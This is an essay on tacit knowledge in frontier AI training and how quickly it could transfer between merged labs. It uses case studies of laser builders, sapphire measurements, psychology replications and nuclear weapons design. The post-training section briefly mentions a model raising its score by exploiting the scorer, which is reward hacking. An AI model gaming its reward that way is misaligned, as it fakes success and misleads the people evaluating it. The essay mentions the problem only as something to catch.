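# Tacit Knowledge in Frontier AI Training and How Fast It Can Pass Between Teams

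## What tacit knowledge is and where a training run depends on it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words, diagrams or code, and perhaps nobody can, so it passes mainly from person to person. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, store and copy without meeting whoever had it first. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s, and sociologists have since traced its influence in laser building, nuclear weapons design and veterinary surgery. Training a large AI model draws on both kinds. A lab owns papers, code, data and records of its earlier training runs (a training run is one continuous attempt to train a model, from random settings or a saved state to the finished model). Its staff also know things that are in none of those files.

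If two rival labs merged and opened all their papers, code and data to each other, what would each still be unable to do? Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading American labs would "voluntarily" merge under government direction because a start-up cannot defend itself against all-out espionage. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly described to his staff a "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in which the main labs would merge or pool their research in one international consortium to head off an uncoordinated arms race. This account comes from The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information.

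In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought leaned against a single project, with much uncertainty, because it would concentrate power. Forethought expected pooled computing power to speed up a single project and bureaucracy to slow it down. The merged teams would also lose time learning each other's methods, and how much time depends on how much of that knowledge is unwritten.

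### Polanyi's idea and Collins's three kinds

Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand strangers but usually cannot say how. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this leaves open whether a person merely cannot tell everything she knows at one time or can never tell some parts of it. An interviewer with enough time could get all of an engineer's knowledge only in the first case.

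Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists at work since the early 1970s, uses a looser definition. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or did not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Including what they did not set out matters here because when two labs merge, the shared files lack both the tricks that nobody could document and those that nobody has documented.

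Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he summarises in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise that a colleague needs telling. An engineer may know that one source of web text ruins a model unless she filters it in a particular way, and never think to mention it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Model training needs rather little of it. The nearest example is probably an experienced engineer's ability to glance at the curve of a model's prediction error and see that something is wrong before she can say what.

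*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the unwritten rules of a language, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. An AI lab relies on this kind of knowledge when it decides which of a model's two answers to a delicate question is better, because that depends on what people generally consider helpful, rude or evasive.

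Collins grades relational tacit knowledge as weak, somatic as medium and collective as strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit. He thinks that people could in principle spell out the first two, but that nobody can yet foresee how to spell out the third. Stephen Turner disputes that the collective kind exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins confuses claims about what is logically necessary with factual claims about groups, and that a social account of people's capacities for understanding would explain just as much. The dispute could matter for hiring. If good judgement belongs to individuals, a lab can acquire it a few people at a time, but if it belongs to a group, it might fade in people who leave. But two AI labs already share most of their wider culture. When Collins followed a Russian and a Scottish physics group that were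 trying to share a method, he found no sign that the deepest, language-like knowledge had to pass between them, because both already spoke the same "language of science".

Model training also differs from physics in that a team can more easily use a rule without understanding it. According to Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle, a rider who tilts by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human can ride by following this formula, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins concluded that this aspect of cycling is therefore "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that the robot changes nothing about what the human rider knows, which seems right for cyclists. In an AI lab, however, a machine follows the rule. Once somebody has turned the rule into working code, another team can run the code and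 get the benefit, an option that physicists with a delicate apparatus mostly lack. Not understanding the rule becomes a problem later, when that team wants to change something.

### Four things a newcomer may be missing

The case of the Russian and Scottish groups involved several different obstacles that would all have looked the same from outside. The groups were measuring sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which is roughly how slowly a crystal stops ringing after it is set vibrating. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million, and for about twenty years no laboratory outside Moscow got past about 50 million. In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow.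 They still had no high reading. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work the group measured a Q above 100 million.

Plain secrecy may have partly held the West back. The early Russian work was for cruise-missile guidance, and the Moscow team let others think it had special crystals. AI labs have similar secrets, such as which data they buy and how they filter it. Under common ownership, a manager can order people to share these secrets.

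Other things were missing because nobody had bothered to write them down. The Glasgow physicists pumped air out of their chamber for about two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final run, so that he could make more attempts in a day. A published report would hardly mention the vacuum in a trial run. In an AI lab, the equivalent is the settings that a team tried and dropped. An order to disclose works here too, provided that somebody knows what to ask for, but often nobody does. Collins calls this "mismatched salience", where the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling and the newcomer does not know what to ask. A book by the Moscow team did mention that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the supporting thread touched the crystal, but the Glasgow group used a laboratory grease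 and changed to lard only after watching Checkhov.

An order to share knowledge doesn't help when the expert does not know that a detail matters. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge. One person does part of the job in a certain way out of habit, a visitor picks up the habit, and neither notices that anything important has passed between them. For example, training runs might be stable because an old script drops extremely long documents beforehand, though nobody remembers that it does. Thornton doubts whether such details count as knowledge, since nobody knows them. He may well be right, but when labs merge, a team that copies the whole system still gets the benefit of the script, which a team rebuilding the system from a description would miss.

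Experts also know some things well that they cannot put into words. With too much grease on the thread the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. One of the Glasgow experimenters judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal, and told Collins that there was "a feel for what's enough". Sometimes the group used human grease instead, drawing the thread behind an ear as Checkhov had shown them, and found that only some members had the right skin for it. It is just as hard to explain how much care a job needs. Checkhov would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he accepted a reading that the Glasgow group would have accepted in a morning. An engineer may likewise be unable to say how bad an error curve has to look before she stops a run that costs a fortune every day. Even if she tries in good faith to explain, her colleagues will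 still have to sit with her through a few nights when a run goes badly to learn it.

### The decisions inside a training run

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text from a very large collection. The team must first decide how much web text, computer code, books and scientific papers to include in that collection. Teams test their choices with ablations, experiments in which they train small models with and without one ingredient and compare them. But a mixture that suits a small run may not suit a large one. Suppose a team has a good collection of mathematics containing 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its small tests favour a mixture with 5 per cent mathematics. A test run of 100 billion tokens uses half of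 the collection. A full run of 10 trillion tokens would need 500 billion tokens of mathematics, so the model would go through the same texts fifty times, and it would gain little from repeating them long before the fiftieth pass. Someone must decide how far to depart from the mixture that did best in the tests, and what data to use in place of the missing mathematics.

The team also chooses the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their width and how they connect. Much of this is public. But researchers keep publishing improvements, and many of them help in a small experiment but do nothing, or do harm, in a big one. No team can test them all at full size, so experienced staff develop a sense of which ones to ignore.

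Next come the hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before or during training. The learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights, shows most clearly why a setting that works on a small model can fail on a large one. A unit in the model computes a sum over n inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The usual optimisers, the programs that adjust the weights, move each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. These moves tend to push the sum y in the same direction, so together they change it by about η × n × |x| per step, where |x| is the typical size of an input. If the layer grows from 1,024 inputs to 16,384 and η stays the same, each step shifts the output sixteen times as far, and training that was stable in the small model may diverge in the large one.

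Engineers know about this, and the remedy (in the simplest case, shrink η as n grows) is published. Because this knowledge is explicit, a merged lab would have it immediately. But besides being wider, the large model has more layers, and its training run lasts longer, processes more text at each step and often uses lower-precision arithmetic to save time. A rule that corrects for one of these changes may not correct for all of them together. A team can try fifty learning rates on a small model, but on the largest it gets one attempt, perhaps two, and has to decide how much speed to give up to reduce the risk of a failed run.

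The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers spread the work over thousands. Some chips hold different layers, others hold slices of the same layer, and whole groups work on different batches of text and then compare results. The best division depends on the model and on the cables between the machines. Chip failures also become more frequent as runs get larger. If each chip breaks down on average once in five years, a test on 64 chips will run for about four weeks before one fails, while a run on 16,000 chips will lose one about every three hours. People who have only worked at the smaller scale have little experience with these failures, and have probably never had to find the one chip in 16,000 that keeps working but returns wrong numbers.

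During the run, staff watch the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. It should fall quickly at first and then very slowly, but occasionally it jumps. After such a loss spike, the loss may recover within the hour or the run may be ruined, and the two cases can look alike at the start. The staff can wait, which wastes thousands of chip-hours if they guess wrong, or they can stop and go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Engineers at Meta kept a logbook of such decisions when they trained OPT-175B, their attempt at a model like OpenAI's GPT-3.

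Only part of the knowledge about using checkpoints is explicit. A standard formula gives how often to save one. If saving takes a time δ and something breaks on average every M, the best interval is about √(2δM). With a two-minute save and a breakdown every 164 minutes, as in the example of the 16,000 chips, the best interval is about 26 minutes. No comparable formula determines which checkpoint to return to after a spike, whether to skip the text that came just before it, or whether to lower the learning rate permanently. Restarting without changing anything may cause the same spike again.

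Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful one. People write sample answers and compare answers the model has written. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems while a program adjusts it to favour answers that score well. The code for this stage can be short. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing problems that are neither too easy nor hopeless, and in noticing when the score is rising because the model is exploiting the scorer instead of solving the problems. Someone must eventually read the answers and decide whether they are good, which takes the same kind of judgement as the baker's.

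### How researchers infer that tacit knowledge is there

Researchers cannot observe tacit knowledge directly, so they look for signs of it. They either watch and question experts to find judgements they make reliably but cannot state as rules, or look at who can repeat a piece of work from documents alone. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses both kinds of evidence, drawing on bomb designers' recollections and the record of how the weapons spread.

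An expert's failure to state a rule doesn't show that none exists, since someone else might find it. Collins says that there is no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat, but a sceptic could reply that a sensitive balance might have measured them by weighing the thread before and after greasing. Experts also have an interest in claiming that nobody can write down their skill, because staff with such skills are hard to replace. A lab that wants to keep its independence could make the same argument about its whole workforce.

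Attempts to copy from documents give stronger evidence, because their success or failure is public. In Collins's early study of laser builders, which Thornton quotes, no scientist succeeded with written sources alone. But a copy can also fail for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge. The copier may lack the equipment, which in AI often means the money for chips, or the original team may have withheld something. The copier may also give up too early, which is more likely if they half suspect that the original result was false. A physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it could. Collins suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a result first took and how many it still takes, so that others know how long to persist. Two merged labs could count these attempts from their own logs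 in an afternoon.

The Glasgow group had a misleading failure of this kind. After his first visit, Checkhov left them a piece of sapphire that was supposed to have a high Q. They worked on it for three weeks and tried twenty ways of hanging it, but never got a Q above about 20 million. To an outsider, they would obviously have seemed to lack skill. Then Checkhov looked through the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. The group kept going only because a week beside him at the bench had convinced them that he was honest and very good at his work.

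A successful copy can also be misleading, because skilled people can sometimes reinvent what the documents leave out. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. A success without contact between the teams may show only that the copiers already had most of the skill they needed. Rival AI labs would start from much the same position, since they train similar models on similar chips.

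Comparing the same people before and after they meet the expert is more informative. The Glasgow case comes close to this, but Checkhov brought a new crystal with him in 1999, and a better crystal alone could explain a better reading. Two later results count against that explanation. The group got a similar value from sapphire grown in America, and one of its members afterwards repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russians present.

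## The TEA laser: why laboratories could not copy it from papers

In January 1970, most British laser physicists learned from a short note in *New Scientist* that a Canadian defence laboratory had built a new kind of gas laser. Eighteen months later, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill reached them. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five Canadian and American laboratories involved in passing the skill to Britain. He found nobody who had made the laser work from written sources alone.

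### The laser and its builders

A carbon dioxide laser works by sending an electrical discharge through the gas, whose molecules take up energy and release it as infrared light. Packing in more gas gives a more powerful beam, but at higher pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc, a thin spark that misses most of the gas. Nobody else had got a laser of this kind to work above about half an atmosphere. The Canadians, whose laboratory Collins calls Origin, used pulses too short for an arc to build up. They also sent the discharge across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The result was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Origin got one running in early 1968 but kept it secret for two years.

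Anyone who had built the simpler "pin-bar" laser could build another in a few days. A later "double-discharge" model could take several weeks because its electrodes were hard to machine. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the failures. A team that fails to copy a large AI model, by contrast, may have too few chips.

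It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. A laboratory that had missed something had a device that looked like a laser but did nothing. Success was less clear over a longer period. One physicist said that big lasers worked unpredictably, perhaps one day in five, so laboratories avoided demonstrating them.

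Collins found the British laboratories by asking at each one who else was building the laser. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications, and looked up who had cited the first articles. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four, and the citations one, all of which he already had. So he probably spoke to nearly everyone in Britain who was working on the problem at the time, though that was only seven laboratories.

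### What passed on paper and what passed in person

The early articles left a lot out. A journal rejected Origin's first submission as not particularly interesting, and the article that appeared in June 1970 had too little detail for anyone to build a laser from it. The omissions were partly deliberate. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done something but never enough for someone else to do it, because then "they know as much as you do".

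Some builders also had preprints and internal reports, but those who tried to work from these failed too. A much fuller article appeared later, with scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool, and the manufacturers' part numbers. Before trying to follow it, an American university group telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them. Collins did not yet know whether their laser worked. His study therefore shows that ordinary scientific writing was not enough, but it does not show how much unusually careful writing could have helped.

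Every laboratory that copied the laser had been in contact with one that already had a working model. Collins counted twelve transfers of information that laboratories had used to build their early lasers. In four, someone moved temporarily, through a visiting fellowship, a student placement or a period of work at the source laboratory. The other eight needed only visits and telephone calls, although a laboratory whose first attempt failed often had to visit or telephone again.

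In eleven of the twelve transfers, the two laboratories already had some connection. In six cases they had exchanged information before, about other lasers or electronics, and in five, people at the two laboratories knew each other directly or indirectly. One transfer came about because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of somebody in another department of the source laboratory. Only one laboratory got its information simply by writing a letter, and that link seemed fragile until it sent students to work at the source. AI researchers change employers and keep their friends, so two rival labs would probably start with many such connections.

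The person giving the advice had to have built a laser. People told Collins about two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. Such a person can repeat what he has heard, but has no experience of faults to draw on when the laser does not work. If two labs that plan to merge appoint a small liaison team to study one side's methods and explain them to the other, the laser builders' experience suggests that the team's members should have trained large models themselves.

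In a passage from his 1985 book *Changing Order*, reproduced in seminar notes titled *Collins*, Collins wrote that a learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact with a successful builder, and that some failed even then. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but theirs did not work. They could not explain why, and they gave up.

Laboratories sometimes built a laser without another laboratory's help. Grimbledon, Collins's name for a British defence laboratory, and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building a double-discharge laser, though neither seems to have thought of the simpler pin-bar design. Leading AI labs are more like Grimbledon than like the university departments that were starting from nothing. Each can already train a large model and would need another lab's help only with particular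 techniques.

### The long lead and the banister rail

The source laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how they worked. An expert in this position can leave out something essential without meaning to, as happened with inductance.

Inductance is the tendency of a circuit to resist a sudden change in current. In the 2021 interview with Physics Today, Collins explained how it made some physicists' lasers fail. A large, heavy capacitor stored the charge for each pulse. A physicist who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and then needed a long lead to connect it to the top electrode. The laser would not work because the long lead had too much inductance. Physicists who had visited a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

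A rough calculation shows why a wire could matter so much. When a capacitor discharges through a simple circuit with little resistance, the current takes a time t to reach its peak:

t = (π/2)√(LC)

Here L is the inductance and C is the capacitance. A wire adds very roughly one microhenry of inductance per metre. Suppose the capacitor is 0.02 microfarads and the lead accounts for nearly all the inductance. The current then peaks after about 70 billionths of a second with a 10-centimetre lead, and after about 220 billionths, three times as long, with a one-metre lead. The laser only works if the pulse is over before an arc can form. Both circuits have the same diagram, because a circuit diagram shows how the parts are connected but not how long the leads are.

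A visitor could copy the frame without knowing why it was there, and his laser would work. In a similar case from the 1974 study, a spokesman at Origin said that only his earlier experience let him see why another laboratory's laser worked. That laser depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people then thought insignificant. An AI lab that receives another lab's complete code is better off than the physicist with the diagram, since running the code reproduces many details that nobody noticed. But the code may depend on the original cluster of chips, for instance on how fast the machines exchange data. A team that moves the code to different machines may unknowingly change something it depends on.

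Copying can also pass on requirements that serve no purpose. The electrodes of one double-discharge model had to curve away at the edges, in a shape called a Rogowski profile, to keep the electric field even. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found this too difficult. Another British laboratory had cut the shapes roughly, using templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by cooperating, which was as much as the equipment for a whole laser might cost.

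The experts had succeeded with precise electrodes, so neither they nor a learner who trusted them had any reason to try less precise ones. An AI lab's training recipe probably contains unnecessary steps too, such as a filtering step that somebody added after a bad run two years ago. Researchers can look for these steps with ablations, but a step that is useless in a small model might prevent failures in a large one. The new team may well copy everything at first, which is safer but slower.

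A merger would help more than a teacher in one respect, because it could show which steps are unnecessary. Nobody at the source laboratory could have told the struggling group that rough electrodes would work, because only laboratories that had departed from the instructions knew it. Two AI labs that have reached similar results with different methods can compare their recipes. If one lab skips a step that the other thinks essential, that step is a good candidate for an ablation.

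### Rivals who answered questions

The laboratory that failed with the electrodes could have asked its neighbours, but the British university departments hardly helped one another, and nearly all the useful information in Britain passed through Grimbledon. Not knowing who else was working on the laser explains little of this. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the other six laboratories, neither laboratory knew of the other's work on it. But Grimbledon could have given any of them the full list of names, and they seem not to have been much interested in it. When Collins told laboratories who else was working on the problem, they arranged no new contacts. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and it did not follow this up either.

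He attributed this mainly to competition. A funding body had rejected one university's grant application because it was too similar to another's. More often, people vaguely feared that a larger laboratory would pick up their ideas and move faster. Grimbledon was so far ahead and so well equipped that it had little to lose from talking to universities.

Nearly everyone told Collins that anybody could come and look around, and nobody refused a visit outright. But to protect themselves, some scientists showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not think to ask about. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". They admitted this to Collins only when he pressed them on technical details. They were more open with him than with other physicists,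 presumably because he was not going to build a laser.

This kind of concealment would be hard to stop in a merged AI lab. If a manager orders two teams to answer each other's questions, they will answer truthfully, but the manager can't tell from outside whether they are holding things back. The motive may also survive the merger. If only one team will lead the next large training run, each has a reason to keep its know-how from the other. The new owner would do better to put people from both teams on the same run and judge them by its result, since an engineer who keeps quiet about a known fault will then suffer from it too.

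### What teaching cost the teachers

Even laboratories that were willing to share had limited time to do so. Grimbledon became less accessible because the enquiries were a burden. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that demands to appear at conferences and give lectures had halted his development programme for a year. He estimated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement.

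Much of that travel was publicity, which a merged lab could do without. But other physicists wanted to see this man because he had built the laser, and AI labs would have a similar bottleneck. Suppose ten people in a lab know how to keep its largest training run going, and each spends two days a week teaching the other team. The lab has then lost the equivalent of four of its most experienced people, possibly in the middle of a run. The alternative is to have the newcomers sit in on real work, as the Glasgow physicists did with Checkhov. That takes less of the expert's time, but the newcomers learn only about the problems that happen to come up.

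Some of the knowledge could pass without any teaching. Origin and another North American laboratory sold patent rights to two Canadian firms, which began to manufacture the laser. The firms received engineers' drawings, which the visiting physicists had not, but the two laboratories still gave them continuing advice. By the time of the study, one British laboratory had failed to build its own laser and bought a finished one, so it had a working beam without having learned to build the laser.

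### Sapphire: twenty years of failure and three weeks of shared work

The sapphire measurements took about twenty years to copy, much longer than the laser, and Collins attributes "at least some of this delay" to a lack of tacit knowledge. Yet the Glasgow and Moscow physicists worked together for only about three weeks, spread over roughly a year, before they got a high reading. The last of these weeks included ninety hours in the laboratory.

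Working alone was slow partly because several faults could hide one another. The Q of a crystal is high when it loses little energy in each vibration, so 1/Q measures the loss. Losses add up, and the physicists measure the crystal together with everything that touches it:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(thread) + 1/Q(clamp) + …

Suppose the crystal's true Q is 400 million and the set-up has three faults, in the thread, the grease and the clamp, each adding a loss of 1/(170 million). The physicists measure about 50 million. Fixing one fault raises the reading to about 70 million, fixing two raises it to about 120 million, and fixing all three raises it to 400 million. Someone who improves the grease and gains 20 million has little sign that he is close to a much higher Q, and may well conclude that the crystal is poor.

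Checkhov changed several things at once. The Glasgow group had hung its crystals on steel piano wire, and he replaced it with a very fine Chinese silk, which the Russians had chosen by trial and error after other silks gave lower readings. He adjusted the clamp by tiny amounts, since it had to grip the thread sharply at the point of entry without cutting it. He also made the thread as short as possible. If one of the thread's natural frequencies matches the crystal's, the thread drains the crystal's energy, and a match is less likely with a short thread because its frequencies are further apart. The Glasgow physicists had sensibly used threads about as long as those they would eventually need in a gravitational-wave detector, but this led to many wasted set-ups.

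The Moscow team's book had a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread. Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing in which the length meant nothing. Readers needed to see the apparatus to know that the thread really was that short. The laser builders had the opposite problem, because their circuit diagram left out a length that mattered.

The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to continue. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results because the only very high readings had come from Moscow. The Cold War had left them with few personal ties to Russian scientists and little idea how to rank Russian research groups. The Moscow group's leader, Vladimir Braginsky, was well known in the field, but he had publicly disagreed with a famous American experimentalist about an earlier result. Without better evidence, it was reasonable to stop after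 a few months of failure.

After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed the results, though they had not seen a single high reading. Their leader told Collins that Checkhov would suggest a slight change and the measurement would improve, or he would warn that a change would make it worse, and it did. Repeated correct predictions like these are decent evidence that someone knows what he is doing. They were enough here partly because many faults can lower a Q reading, but very few can raise it by accident. If Checkhov was competent and honest, the high readings were probably real.

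In AI, trust in a colleague's competence and honesty would do less to establish that a result is sound. A model can get an excellent test score by accident, for example because its training data included the test questions, and the honest engineer who reports the score may not know. Trust would matter more when a run goes badly. When an engineer from the other lab says that a loss spike will pass and that nobody should restart the run, her new colleagues have only minutes to decide whether to believe her. This will be easier if they have already seen her be right about smaller things.

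The twenty years are a poor measure of how long such a skill takes to pass between teams that both want to share it. For most of that time the Russians and the Western groups were barely in touch, and the Moscow team let others suspect that it had special crystals. Three weeks is too low an estimate, because the Glasgow physicists had years of experience with similar measurements and also worked on the problem by themselves between visits. The case suggests that two skilled teams cooperating on one difficult technique would need between several weeks and a year.

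### Beyond lasers and crystals

Collins warned that his laser builders were not typical scientists and that their field probably suited his argument unusually well. The field was so new that few of them had learned the relevant skills as students, so they had to learn them while he was asking questions. In an older field, people learn much of their tacit knowledge during training, and a visiting sociologist would see less of it being passed on. The work was also experimental, so much of the knowledge was embodied in objects he could look at. He expected his argument to hold for theoretical science too, but for philosophical reasons, since he had not studied any.

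The warning partly applies to AI. Training at the largest scale is also new, and few people learn it at university. But engineers have already carried much of the skill from one lab to another, so the staff of two leading labs should have much more in common than the staff of Origin and a British physics department had in 1970.

Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues tested Collins's claims in a very different science in *Replication After Collins* (2025). They followed 16 Dutch-funded projects, mostly in psychology, in which researchers tried to repeat well-known studies as exactly as possible. They interviewed all 16 project leaders and about 20 of their colleagues, and in six projects they also watched the work. Many of the researchers had expected to follow a recipe, and one said, "We just follow their procedure."

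Many researchers had to ask the original authors for missing details. One said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to them, though she thought the paper was good. Readers had the same trouble with newer and more careful documents. In some projects, many laboratories followed one detailed protocol, yet a laboratory manager on several of these projects still had to go through a protocol with its writers by video call. Another researcher regularly asked her students to repeat her earlier studies, and they usually could not.

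Some skills took more than a conversation to pass on. In one experiment, the experimenter had to be strict and cold to put the participants under stress. A new assistant learned this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked her trainees to go through the experiment as participants first, so they knew how it felt. An assistant learning to use an eye tracker was told to practise on a flatmate until she had a feeling for it, and was given three people's telephone numbers in case she got stuck.

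These findings support Collins's claim that documents leave out things people need to copy the work, and they extend it to psychology, which doesn't use the kind of apparatus he studied. They are weaker evidence of how much is left out, because Brenninkmeijer and colleagues searched their material for themes from his work, including tacit knowledge, and so were likely to find examples. Much of what the psychologists lacked was also ordinary information, such as the meaning of a vague instruction, which the original author could supply by e-mail or in one call. Two merged AI labs could clear up a lot of confusion with as little effort in their first weeks.

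The psychologists also had no sign of success as clear as the laser builders' smoking wall. In one project, the original study had found the expected behaviour in 98 per cent of participants, and the new team argued over whether 75 or 50 per cent would count as a successful repeat. They settled on 75 before collecting any data, partly because they thought reviewers would consider 50 too lenient. In a multi-laboratory project, the researchers agreed on the results but argued at length about whether to call them a replication, because their written criteria, set beforehand, covered only the last part of the experiment. Merged AI labs would face the same question in post-training. A crashed training run is obvious, but if one team trains a model by the other's method, the two teams may disagree about whether it is as good as the original unless they agree beforehand how to compare the models.

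## Nuclear weapons: what new programmes and new staff had to relearn

A physicist could learn to build a TEA laser by visiting one other laboratory, because a few people there knew the whole job. Nuclear weapons programmes, like large AI labs, need far more people in many more trades. Some of these programmes began with much better documents than the laser builders had, including a spy's detailed description of a working bomb, and should have been quick if documents were enough.

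From the slow progress of new nuclear weapons programmes, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded in 1995 that the weapons could be partly "uninvented" if every country stopped designing and testing them for long enough, perhaps two generations. They argued that designers rely on judgement that they form over years of testing and cannot fully write down, so a new programme needs years to build up that judgement even with good documents. Skills also decay when people stop using them, and they disappear if the last people who have them train no successors. After such a long break, people could still build the weapons, but they would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

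Two merging AI labs could lose the same kind of judgement much sooner than after a two-generation halt in work, if the people who have it leave or never work with the other team.

### A plan for forty-three people

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory with 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, and less than three years after Manley's plan it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

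The planners understood the physics well enough that one of them could summarise it for the first recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because he thought the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the nuclear material. But the physicists had little experience of building weapons. They expected the military to supply one major part ready-made and ended up designing and testing most of it themselves. They also needed skills that nobody had anticipated, and at one point they hired an entomologist because biologists were good at handling tiny samples.

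The growth in staff from 43 to 3,000 overstates how much of the missing knowledge was tacit. Some of the new staff came because the laboratory took on a refining job originally planned for elsewhere. In 1944 an unexpected measurement forced the laboratory to abandon one of its main plans, which craft skill could not have prevented. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. It is safer to conclude that experts in one part of a job badly underestimate the other parts. An executive who asks a lab's leading researchers how long a handover will take may get an underestimate like Oppenheimer's, because those researchers have never had to keep thousands of chips working.

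### What the designers could not write down

By the late 1980s, weapons design was an established profession with large computer programs and decades of test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, avoiding anything secret. The designers told them that even the best programs left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 per cent of what they had calculated. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were attempts to understand the physics better rather than trials of a particular weapon.

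Designers needed judgement to know when to trust the computer programs. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a secret textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior colleagues, who also reviewed every design before it went into production. A newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty.

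Some of the designers' decisions were very small, such as whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Parts inevitably picked up such damage in the factories, and it would have cost too much to throw away or fully test every damaged part, so the factories sent designers a report on each one. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. Engineers training an AI model similarly have to decide whether a loss spike matters.

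The designers had a reason to exaggerate the role of judgement, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and their case was stronger if judgement depended on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny its role, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have liked to claim that their programs were enough.

An earlier pause in testing is better evidence because it shows how designers fared without tests. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Older staff recalled that as the pause went on and some senior colleagues left, people, especially the young, came to trust the computer programs more. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons. Staff had become more confident while their knowledge was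 getting worse. A merged AI lab could similarly lose its most experienced engineers and notice nothing wrong until its next very large training run.

According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the laboratories took roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. That figure need not alarm anyone planning a merger of AI labs, because a rival lab's staff have already trained large models. They can also practise on many small models in a week, whereas a weapons designer might wait a long time for a single test.

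### Starting from someone else's design

In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, received a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. They came from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British and spied for the Soviet Union. Khariton's team was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. No one who had worked on the American project was ever part of the team.

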